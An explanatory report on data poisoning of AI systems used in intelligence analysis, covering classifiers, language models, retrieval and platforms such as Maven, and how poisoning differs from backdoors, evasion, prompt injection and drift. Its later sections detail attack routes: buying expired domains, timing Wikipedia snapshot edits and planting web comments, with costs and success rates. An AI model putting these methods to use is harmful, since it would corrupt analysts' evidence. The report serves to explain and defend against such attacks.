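# Data poisoning of the AI systems used in intelligence analysis

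## AI in intelligence analysis and the data it depends on

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of data that an AI system learns from or retrieves, so that its output becomes wrong. It matters to intelligence agencies because their analysts increasingly use AI systems, which depend on enormous quantities of data, some of it produced by others. The issue became more pressing in November 2026, when the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found a breach in a system for analysing public material, as Volz, Pager and Barnes reported in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*.

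An analyst might ask an AI system whether a certain tanker met another ship at sea last week and transferred its oil. The system might answer that the two ships probably met on Tuesday night, about forty miles offshore. That answer could draw on a satellite picture in which software has marked two hulls side by side, an intercepted radio call, a trade-press story about the tanker's new owner, and a purchased file of ship-tracking signals with a nine-hour gap in it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and mapping for the US government, already pays the satellite company Planet Labs to detect ship-to-ship transfers and "dark" ships, meaning ships that hide their movements. The latest option on that contract is worth $22 million, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness*.

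### Three kinds of system

The software that marked the two hulls is a classifier, a model that sorts an image or a signal into one of a fixed set of categories. NGA buys a good deal of this work from companies. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, described a contract under which the satellite company Maxar Intelligence finds and classifies aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars, and delivers the results within hours of taking the picture. Other classifiers work on radar, sound, thermal images or radio traffic. A classifier outputs only a category, a location and usually a confidence score.

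The paragraph on the analyst's screen came from a language model, which takes in text and produces text: summaries, translations, drafts, answers. Staff of the US Defense Department reach such models through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have since joined it, and 3 million military and civilian workers have access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using the portal. Before it, he said, perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI at all, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported. (Since November his office has been the Super Intelligence Office, and official papers now often have "SI" where they used to have "AI".)

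Those figures cover all kinds of employees, and in the portal's early months, people who liked it mostly valued it for memos, slides and award paperwork, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The CIA provides better evidence about intelligence work. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI had produced the agency's first intelligence report without human involvement, and that all its analytic platforms would have built-in "AI co-workers" within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency had tested 300 AI projects in the preceding year. It wants the assistants to help draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

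A decision-support system pulls many feeds into one store, runs classifiers and language models over them, and gives the user a map, a ranked list or a recommendation. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines such systems by six functions. They ingest data, generate insights for particular users, let those users build their own displays and reports, automate steps that follow a decision, share the common store with others, and connect directly to existing systems. Ingestion matters most for data poisoning. It covers social media, material straight from the internet and commercial feeds as well as sensor readings and intelligence reports, and it includes adding new streams in the middle of an operation.

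The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon and which grew out of a 2017 project to label drone footage. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Palantir's demonstrations show Maven drawing on more than 150 sources. Defense officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Nobody is checking Maven's input by reading it, since keeping up would take 25,000 people each reading a page every two minutes for eight hours a day.

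Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The war against Iran took place between those dates. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands. Its attraction is the labor it saves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite an Army corps that in 2022 did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Presumably some of the people no longer needed for that work used to look at the raw data.

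Palantir also sells a platform called MetaConstellation, which is similar to the system in the tanker example. It combines data from satellites, radar and acoustic detectors with ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and lets users ask questions in plain English. This description comes from *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which adds that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny. The user counts also call for some caution because they come from officials promoting the systems.

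### What a model learns and what it looks up

Decision-support programs have existed since the 1970s, and the early ones ran on rules that people wrote by hand. If such a program went wrong, somebody could in principle find the bad rule. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data instead, so their errors cannot be traced to a handwritten rule.

To a computer, a satellite picture is a grid of numbers. The ship classifier is a long calculation that turns this grid into a score for each category, such as tanker, fishing boat or warship. The calculation contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. The training set is a collection of pictures that people have already labelled with the right answer. During training, software runs each picture through the calculation, compares the scores with the label, and adjusts each parameter slightly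 in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes, the average error over the training set is low. Developers hope it will also be low on pictures that nobody has labelled. Maven's classifiers learned from millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware.

The training procedure does not check labels against the actual ships, so a picture of a fishing boat labeled "tanker" changes the model's parameters just as a correctly labeled picture would.

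Language models train in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The software hides the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the actual next word is the right answer. No human has to label the text or even read it, so models can train on trillions of words.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for a shorter time and on a smaller, specialised set of examples, starting from the parameters set in the first round. An agency might fine-tune a general model on several thousand old reports so that it handles naval terms properly and writes in the house style. The model keeps much of what it learned in the first round. Agencies can do only a limited amount of this training with secret data. Harper reports that the Defense Department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data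 centres and is asking Congress for money to set up government-owned ones. For now, most of the heavy training probably happens outside government, on data the developer chose, and secret material is added later by less intensive methods.

The lightest of these is a retrieval system, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them, commonly by turning each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When the analyst asks about the tanker, the software converts her question in the same way, finds the closest passages and passes them to the language model with the question. The model uses them to write its answer. A document that arrives in the morning can therefore shape an answer in the afternoon, and once somebody deletes it and its index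 entry, it can no longer turn up in a search. Deleting a bad example from a training set does much less, because a model already trained on it stays affected until someone retrains or replaces it.

The reliability of a retrieval system depends heavily on who supplies its documents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, an Army chatbot for recruiters that draws on a curated collection of approved procedures. GenAI.mil's version of Gemini, by contrast, can ground its answers in stored Google search results. The Pentagon presented this as a protection against invented answers, while some service members worried that it would let bad data in, according to BGR. Both may well be right, since material from the open web can correct some errors and introduce others.

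### From the satellite to the analyst

The tanker picture passes through a surprising number of hands before it reaches her.

Whoever took the image handles it first. It could come from a government satellite, but under the contract that Taylor described, Maxar uses both its own satellites and those of a partner, Satellogic. In another NGA contract, Maxar Intelligence, now called Vantor, draws on third-party optical and radar satellites, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*. So the company that sells the agency imagery analysis may not have taken the images itself.

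The rest of the data behind the answer comes from other sources. The agency's own equipment, or an ally's, picked up the radio call. The tanker's transponder broadcasts the ship's name and position, companies with receivers collect these tracking signals, and data vendors resell them, so this evidence originates with the subject of the inquiry. The trade-press story was scraped, meaning that software automatically copied it from a website, and almost anyone can write material that gets scraped.

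The next step is cleaning and labelling the images. Workers or programs remove duplicates and unusable images, correct distortions, then draw a box around each ship and label its category. A contractor, Enabled Intelligence, labels data for NGA programmes. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company took on a subcontractor, Seekr, to build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that speed up both the labelling and its quality checks. The contractor's accuracy standard is 95 percent. If that means 95 correct labels in 100, one label in twenty can be wrong by accident, and deliberately wrong labels could be hidden among these errors.

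The labelled picture then goes into storage, and the Pentagon wants to connect its data stores. Its AI office links 800 data sources and reaches about 3 million users, and officials expect every part of the department to share its data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Most of those users can presumably read the data but not change it. Outside companies also handle data at this stage, or at least build the software that does. Palantir, for example, develops Maven, which the government owns.

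A stored picture can be added to a training set and alter a classifier's parameters, or a trained classifier can examine it and file the result in an index for people and other programs to search. Contractors are involved in both uses. For its NGA work, Maxar brought in Striveworks for the platform that runs the models and Enabled Intelligence to validate them, so a labelling company also helps test classifiers. Because NGA is buying finished detections under this contract, it may never hold the training set used to produce them.

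The analyst sees the result of all this as a line in a list or a sentence in a summary, and can open the picture in a click or two if she has time. Her own report may then be used as data too. Maven takes in intelligence reports, and the Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, so the output of one system can become input to the next.

### Why agencies mix secret and public data

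Agencies combine bought and scraped data with secret intelligence because each source provides information the others lack, although keeping them separate would be simpler. An intercepted call may reveal what a ship's captain said but not where he was. An image may show two ships without identifying them, while tracking data may name the ships but have a gap at the crucial time. Public and commercial sources also cover far more of the world than secret collection can, and reports based only on them are easier to share with allies and people without security clearance. Volz and colleagues note that purchased data sets can be highly revealing when an agency combines them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give a military example in which a system combines intercepted calls between commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and posts by nearby civilians, then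 gives analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and sourcing.

Fusion of this kind can produce conclusions that appear in no source document. This is much of its value, but it also makes the conclusions hard to check, because there is no original to compare them with. Classification markings are little help because they indicate how secret an answer is, not how reliable it is, and a paragraph on a top-secret system may be based on a web page.

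Commercial language models add another, much larger body of outside data. The Pentagon runs them on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven used Claude until the department dropped Anthropic over a dispute about contract terms, and Maven's users have since worked with ChatGPT and Grok. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

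An agency with several models can compare their answers. But each model has its own training set, which the agency has never seen and the developer describes only in general terms. These sets consist largely of text from the public web and overlap heavily, so two models may agree only because they were trained on the same pages. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the commercial models inside decision-support systems may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. Installing a model on a network with no internet connection protects it from new outside data but does not remove what it learned in training.

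## What data poisoning is and what it is not

An AI system can mislabel a warship as a fishing boat because somebody tampered with its data, or for several innocent reasons. The analyst sees the same wrong label either way, but the agency has to tell these cases apart because a planted error has to be investigated as well as fixed.

Two conditions determine whether most cases count as data poisoning. First, somebody must deliberately insert or alter data to make the system's output wrong. Second, the system must learn from or retrieve that data, which excludes the picture or question it is currently working on.

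### The definition in symbols

Let D be the clean training set and P the set of false items that the attacker adds. P has at most n items, because every attacker faces some limit on how much they can slip in. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for all the model's parameters together. L(D ∪ P, θ) is the total error that a model with parameters θ makes on the clean and false items combined, where the sign ∪ means pooling the two sets. The developer trains in the ordinary way and ends up with the parameters that make this error smallest:

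θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

The result is θ(P), and not just θ, because it depends on what the attacker added. Now let A be a score for how well a set of parameters serves the attacker. The attacker's problem is:

choose P, with no more than n items, to maximise A(θ(P))

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the problem in much this form, with the developer's calculation nested inside the attacker's. Training works as designed, and the attacker exploits it by predicting how the false items will affect the result. The same scheme covers an attacker who changes existing items, since changing an item amounts to removing it from D and adding a false version to P.

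For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the normal length in hours of a gap in a tanker's tracking signal, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between θ and the gaps on record. The θ that minimizes this error is the average gap. With 98 genuine gaps averaging 4 hours, θ is 4. A state that smuggles oil wants longer gaps to look normal, so it adds two false records of 54 hours each, which raises the average to (98 × 4 + 2 × 54) / 100 = 5. Anybody who looked through the records would notice two gaps of 54 hours. False records of 8 hours would attract less attention, but the state would need 33 of them to have the same effect.

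Real models have far too many parameters for this calculation, and an outsider rarely knows D or the details of training. Attackers can partly get around this by developing the poison on a substitute model and hoping it also works on the target. The formula describes the best possible poison, which hardly any attacker will achieve, but cruder attempts also count as data poisoning.

### When only the documents change

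In a retrieval system, the model has already been trained and its parameters θ stay fixed. The attacker instead adds documents P to the document store S. When the analyst asks a question q, the software searches the enlarged store and returns passages R(q, S ∪ P), and the model writes its answer from q and those passages. The attacker chooses P to make that answer as useful to them as possible.

A false document planted where the system searches affects an answer only when someone's question retrieves it, while false training data can in principle affect any answer. An attacker who plants such a document therefore has to predict a search rather than a round of training.

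Specialists disagree on whether to call this second kind of tampering poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, reserves the word for attacks on training and treats control over documents that a model reads while running as a separate capability. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, also defines data poisoning in terms of the training set. But *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories". The wider usage seems better suited to intelligence work, because an analyst who reads a false sentence about a tanker usually cannot tell whether it came from the model's parameters or the document store, and a foreign actor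 could plant the same story in both. The two need different repairs, so an agency still has to find out where the sentence came from.

Researchers distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which an intruder directly edits the model's parameters or the training program. Model poisoning can corrupt a model even if its training data is clean.

### Three aims

The score A can stand for quite different things, and the choice largely decides how visible the attack will be.

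In untargeted degradation, the attacker tries to make the model's error on ordinary test data as high as possible. A foreign service might get into a labelling contractor's files and scramble ship labels until the classifier confuses tankers with ferries and the analysts go back to counting ships by hand. In one of the earliest published attacks, in 2008, researchers filled spam messages with long runs of words from normal mail, so that an email filter learned to block normal mail as well. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard accuracy measures usually reveal such attacks, because the whole model gets worse. The agency may still lose the money it spent on training, and perhaps some of its confidence in the replacement model.

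Targeted poisoning aims to cause one chosen error while leaving the rest of the system working. Zhao and colleagues define the target as a particular input paired with a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. The attacker chooses the poisoned data so that the trained model fits that false pair as closely as possible. In an example from Hershkovitz, someone labels pictures of enemy vehicles "civilian trucks" in the training set of a drone-imagery system, and the system then under-reports threats. Overall accuracy may hardly change. If those vehicles make up 1 percent of the test pictures, getting every one of them wrong lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, and if the test pictures carry the same false labels, measured accuracy doesn't fall at all.

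A poisoning attack can also target a whole group. Hershkovitz imagines a model for spotting online radicalisation that works normally for most people but rates posts by one religious minority as high-risk. Vassilev and colleagues consider targeted poisoning very hard to defend against.

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, sets it off. Gu and colleagues demonstrated one in an image classifier in 2017. They put a small patch on some of the training pictures and gave them a false label, and the classifier learned to connect the patch with that label. It worked normally on pictures without the patch. Hershkovitz's study gives an intelligence example, a satellite-imagery tool that classifies any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly.

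Triggers can be ordinary objects as well as marks. Experiments on face recognition have used sunglasses and earrings. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe a trigger that combines a bird and a person. When both appear in a picture, the classifier labels it "car". For a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase or, in principle, a circumstance such as a date or topic.

Kiribuchi and colleagues reasonably regard backdoors as a special kind of targeted poisoning. The trigger lets the attacker decide long after training which ships will benefit and when, which ordinary targeted poisoning does not. But the attacker normally needs to control both the training data and what the finished system sees, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that no other attack in the literature requires both. This is a serious obstacle for many attackers, but a much smaller one for a navy, which owns its ships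 and decides how they are painted.

### Failures that look the same

Evasion means deceiving a model that has already been trained. For example, a ship's crew could cover the deck with a patterned tarpaulin that makes a well-trained classifier miss the ship. In the standard demonstration, which Kiribuchi and colleagues recount, changes too small for people to see made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Evasion is not data poisoning because it alters only the input the model is examining, not the training data or the model's parameters.

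Backdoor poisoning and evasion both involve an altered input, so they are easy to confuse when an agency has only one ship that its classifier mislabelled. Running the same input through a second classifier, trained on data the agency trusts, would help tell them apart. A backdoor trigger should not fool the second classifier, but evasion often does, because different models tend to share the same weaknesses. For the same reason, retraining on clean data can remove a backdoor but will not prevent evasion.

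In indirect prompt injection, a document contains a command that a language model follows. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and the documents it processes as one stream of text. A poisoned document might falsely state that a tanker was in port on Tuesday, whereas an injected command might direct the model to leave the tanker out of its summary. One document can contain both. Software that screens documents for commands may catch the injected command, but it will miss the false statement, which looks like any other statement about a ship.

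**Data drift** is a change in incoming data that no attacker caused and that can lower a model's accuracy. For example, shipyards launch new hull designs, a satellite company changes its camera, or snow covers a port. The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its examples of drift include a data supplier that switches from miles to kilometres and a type of malicious software that the model was not trained on.

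A language model can invent a ship, a date or a source even when no document is false, because it generates probable text rather than text known to be true. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their taxonomy because they involve no adversary. An analyst can ask for the passage behind a claim. If the passage exists and supports the claim, any error is in the document store. If there is no passage, the model more likely invented the claim, but this check cannot rule out false training data, which can also produce a confident claim without a source.

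In **model collapse**, generative models get worse because developers train each generation on the output of the last. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes each round's training data as a mixture in which a share λ is machine-made and the rest is human-made. The model over-produces common patterns and under-produces rare ones, so each round starts with slightly fewer rare cases than the one before. According to the paper, collapse is inevitable without human-made data, but a mixed loop can stay stable if λ remains below a limit that depends on the task.

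Model collapse, in which a model trained on machine-made data can lose rare cases, is a particular worry for intelligence agencies because much of what they look for is rare. Xie and Hu distinguish collapse from poisoning on the grounds that nobody chooses the machine-made data to cause a particular error. They add that collapse mainly concerns generative models, whereas poisoning also works on classifiers.

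### Hard cases

An army sets out inflatable tanks, a satellite photographs them, and a classifier identifies them as tanks. The army has caused an already trained model to misclassify its input, and has perhaps deceived some analysts too. A year later, a contractor adds the same pictures to a training set with the label "tank", and the next classifier learns from them to classify inflatables as tanks.

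Whether this is poisoning depends on what the army intended. If it wanted only to mislead observers or draw fire, the harm to the training set is a by-product and the definition does not cover it. If it expected the other side to train on the pictures, it was poisoning the data through the camera. This is technically possible, since Kiribuchi and colleagues list backdoor attacks that use physical patterns picked up by a model's sensors. An army could easily have both aims, and the agency may never learn what the army intended.

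Propaganda is similarly hard to classify. Hershkovitz distinguishes influence operations, which need people to see the material, from poisoning, which can affect an analyst who never sees it. Suppose a state news site publishes deliberately false stories for foreign voters, and a developer's software happens to collect them for a training set. This is not poisoning, because the site's owners did not intend the stories to enter a model. It would be poisoning if they had published the stories so that such software would collect them. Hershkovitz counts the Pravda network, a Russian-linked influence operation, among the real cases of poisoning, because its material has reached open sources such as Wikipedia from which models may later learn. That makes the network a plausible route for poison, but it is an act of poisoning only if the people behind it intended the material to reach AI models.

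An honest vendor's mislabelled data is not poisoning either, although NSA mentions the two together when it says that third-party data may be inaccurate unintentionally or through malice. In the formula, the vendor's mistakes also form a set P, and the training procedure treats them exactly as it would treat an attacker's. But the second step, where somebody chooses P to maximise A, is missing.

Intent affects the damage as well as the blame. Zhao and colleagues cite work on malware detection by Li and colleagues, who found that carefully choosing which labels to change can do far more harm than changing labels at random. Honest errors often point in different directions and partly cancel out. But a labeller who cannot tell two kinds of frigate apart will make the same mistake every time, and the result can look a lot like an attack. An honest vendor can also pass on data that somebody else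 has poisoned.

The last case is an AI-written report, like the CIA's, that an agency files in its archive. Filing a report that contains an invented detail is not poisoning, because nobody meant to corrupt anything. A retrieval system may still find the report later and present the detail as evidence. If it also finds the model's other summaries of the same event, the analyst may count several sources where there is only one, an old problem that intelligence officers call circular reporting. If a developer trains the next model on many such reports, the agency has created a small version of the loop that Xie and Hu describe.

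If the report's error came from a document that an attacker planted, the error counts as data poisoning. The report then spreads the error, and deleting the planted document no longer removes it.

The definition of data poisoning includes intent so that the term separates attacks from accidents. If any harmful data counted as poison, a harmful typing error would qualify, and an agency could no longer infer from the term that it has an adversary. An engineer who has to repair a classifier might prefer the broader definition, since the repair is much the same either way and nobody would have to judge intent. Under the narrower definition, staff often have to begin the repair before they know whether the data was poisoned.

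### Does sudden change mean an attack?

NSA's rule of thumb is that a sudden, dramatic change in a model's accuracy or incoming data is more likely to come from an attack than from drift, while a slow change is more likely to be drift. This is because intruders often want large effects quickly, and drift ordinarily starts with small losses of accuracy that build up.

Data poisoning has happened to real systems. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and the company took it down. Around the same time, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Both systems updated continuously on whatever the public sent, so the attackers did not have to wait long to affect them.

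Innocent changes can also be sudden. NSA's example of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, would multiply every recorded distance by 1.6 overnight. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) sort natural drift by speed. In sudden drift, the old pattern gives way to the new one at a single moment, as when a sensor breaks. In incremental drift, the data passes through intermediate states. In gradual drift, it alternates between old and new, with the old appearing less and less often. They found that the drift detectors of the time could not distinguish natural drift from an attacker's imitation, and they built one that performed better.

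When attacks are rare, most abrupt changes can be innocent even if most attacks are abrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that a system goes through 100 innocent changes for every attack, and that 10 of those 100 changes and 80 percent of attacks are abrupt. Attacks would then cause about 7 percent of abrupt changes (0.8 out of every 10.8) and about 0.2 percent of gradual ones. On these numbers, an abrupt change is well worth investigating because it is over thirty times as likely as a gradual one to be caused by an attack, but the cause will usually be a software update or a new camera.

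The other half of the rule is more dangerous, because an attacker who knows it can avoid suspicion by working slowly. Zhao and colleagues describe an "accumulative" attack by Pang and colleagues on models that keep learning from live data. The attacker first shifts the model little by little, with no immediate loss of accuracy, so that a final batch of poison does much more damage than it could have done alone. The abrupt change comes only after most of the attack has happened. Hershkovitz gives a hypothetical intelligence case in which a foreign actor manipulates forum posts over several months, until a model that measures public sentiment underestimates hostility in certain regions. Anyone watching the data would see opinion softening, as it would under drift.

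The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, as NSA recommends. If that data contains the poison, every update trains the model on more of it. Vassilev and colleagues report this problem in software that detects attacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain on new readings to keep up with normal changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the software to ignore a real attack later.

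A dormant backdoor evades both parts of the rule, because there may be no change to measure until the trigger appears. Even then, if a classifier examines 10,000 ships in a week and mislabels two that carry the painted symbol, its accuracy falls by only 0.02 of a percentage point. Hershkovitz warns that an adversary could plant a backdoor well in advance and save it for a crisis, when analysts would have the least time to question a label.

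All this assumes that somebody is measuring accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers. Operators of spam filters learn them quickly because users complain. An intelligence agency may wait years to learn whether a classifier identified a ship correctly, and sometimes it never does. Meanwhile, it can watch the incoming data for odd changes, but it will often learn more from finding out who was able to change that data, and when.

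## How an attacker could reach the data

The people who could change an agency's data range from anyone with a website to a cleared employee on a secret network. More access lets an attacker choose more exactly what to change, but it is harder to get and usually easier to trace. Hershkovitz stresses that data poisoning may not require a breach, because leaving false material where future systems will probably collect it can be enough. States can do that, but so can criminals, commercial rivals and people with little money.

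| Access | What the attacker can change | What stays out of reach | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on the open web | Pages, pictures and comments that software may collect | The choice of what to collect, and the filters | Website moderators, dataset maintainers |
| Supplying data, labels or models | The supplier's own product | Other suppliers' data, and what the agency does with the product | The contractor's checkers, the agency's testers |
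| Write access to an unclassified network | Stored documents, tags and search indexes | Classified networks, and originals held elsewhere | Administrators, analysts who open the original |
| An insider, or write access to a classified network | Whatever the account permits, possibly including secret reports and training sets | Records that the account cannot alter | Colleagues, security staff |

Write access means the ability to add, change or delete data in a system, as opposed to only reading it.

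### Publishing on the open web

Publishing false material is easy, but an outsider usually cannot be sure that it will end up in a training set. Most earlier research avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker could already change the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could guarantee that the material is included.

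One method is called split-view poisoning. For reasons of cost, copyright and privacy, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was compiled. In the meantime, some of the websites close, and their domain names expire when the owners stop paying for them. Whoever buys a domain next controls what its old addresses return, so a later user can get different pictures from the ones the maintainers saw.

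If a ship photographer lets his website's domain lapse, an attacker could buy it and put pictures of warships at the addresses where he used to keep his pictures of tankers. The dataset's index would still pair those addresses with the caption "oil tanker". The attacker cannot rewrite the captions or add addresses to the index, so the attack is limited to captions that already exist.

Carlini and colleagues calculated the cost of buying expired domains that hosted images in ten datasets. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. The paper gives two ranges for the share that $1,000 would have bought, 0.02 to 0.79 percent in the text and 0.01 to 0.61 percent in the results table. Older datasets were generally more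 exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even COYO-700M, a new dataset, had 0.1 percent of its images on cheap expired domains the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

Expired domains matter only if people still download from them, so the researchers bought six for each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and logged the requests for a year. After strict filtering to exclude ordinary web traffic, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also ran the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. When they replaced 1,000 images, the model they trained mislabeled a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

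Researchers found no sign that an attacker had bought web domains to poison image datasets. In one dataset, they looked for domains that had changed both owner and pictures, and the only match belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a similar search of LAION-400M. The searches are several years old and would have missed later purchases.

The other attack, frontrunning poisoning, exploits Wikipedia's timetable. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so false edits seldom last long on the live site. Developers, however, train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If t(edit) is the moment of the false edit, t(snapshot) the moment when the copying software reaches that article, and t(reversal) the moment when a volunteer undoes the edit, the attack succeeds whenever

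t(edit) < t(snapshot) < t(reversal)

The false text then stays in the snapshot for good, however quickly the live article recovers.

English Wikipedia's snapshots began on published dates, and the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore use the previous run to predict when each article would be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour. About 32 percent of the edits that were later reversed stayed up for more than an hour. From the timing of snapshots and reversals, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of articles by editing them shortly before they were copied. They worked entirely from Wikipedia's public records and made no edits.

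NSA presents the 6.5 percent figure as the most an attacker could achieve. Carlini and colleagues meant it as a cautious estimate based on timing alone, and they expected Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a mass attack well below it. Those limits would do less to stop an attacker who targeted only a few articles and tried again each time a volunteer undid the edit.

Wikipedia editions in smaller languages are often more exposed. Of 35 non-English editions studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest poisoning rate was 25.3 percent. Small editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Multilingual training sets also rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so a model's knowledge of a minor language or a remote border district may depend on articles that few people watch.

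### Have the weaknesses been closed?

Developers have only a partial defence against pictures that were altered after a dataset was compiled. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets published cryptographic hashes, short codes that let a downloader check whether a picture has changed. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download tool. But pictures also change for innocent reasons, such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but 1.8 million of them no longer matched the originals. A developer who enforces the check there loses well over half of the available pictures, and so has a strong incentive to leave it off. Three large datasets released after the first version of the researchers' paper had no hashes.

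The NSA's May 2025 guidance still told developers to treat both attacks as viable threats. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, repeats the warning about expired domains and notes that developers may keep trusting the servers behind them without checking.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so that volunteers could correct it first. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. In January 2026 Wikimedia went from two snapshots a month to one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, its engineers' task tracker. It apparently did so for other reasons,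 since the discussion there is about reliability and file formats and doesn't mention poisoning, random order or a review period. The change gives an attacker fewer chances a year, but each snapshot stays current for longer.

The export date remains predictable. Wikimedia Phabricator gives the 1st of the month for the database tables that accompany the text. The file containing only current articles still comes from the old system. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a newer system that builds its exports from a separate store of wiki content. It is unclear whether this makes it harder to guess when an article will be copied.

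### Comments and disguised pages

Most web text in training sets comes from general crawls, in which software copies whatever pages it reaches. NSA considers these even riskier than curated lists or Wikipedia, because nobody reviews the pages and there is no trusted original to compare them with. But an attacker cannot be certain of getting anything into the training set this way.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated those odds for comments posted under other people's articles. For a page taken at random from a crawl, the chance that a planted comment reaches the training set is

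P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and detected comments on 3.4 percent. On saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with false ones and ran the usual processing software, which kept 71.9 percent of the comments when it extracted the text. Filters for form, language and quality then let through 5.5 percent of the pages. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives an estimate that false comments could get through processing on about 0.13 percent of all the pages, or one in 750.

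That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large open training set. Graf and colleagues make this comparison to show how large the opening is, but an attacker would have to comment on every available page to use all of it. A smaller campaign seems more realistic. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages, a number that earlier research found sufficient for a backdoor, would need about 190,000 attempts if they chose pages blindly. Skipping pages without comments would reduce this to about 6,300 (250 divided by 0.719 × 0.055), provided that the sites accept the comments, moderators leave them up and the crawler comes back. The simulation could not test these conditions because it rightly did not involve posting on live websites.

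Graf and colleagues found that advertisements do not work as a way to plant poisoned text on somebody else's page, because their wording does not appear in the text that crawlers extract. Some developers also have software rewrite web pages before training on them. This rewriting removed nonsense strings meant to break a model, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived it. Plain false statements, the kind of poison most relevant to intelligence work, are therefore also among the more durable kinds.

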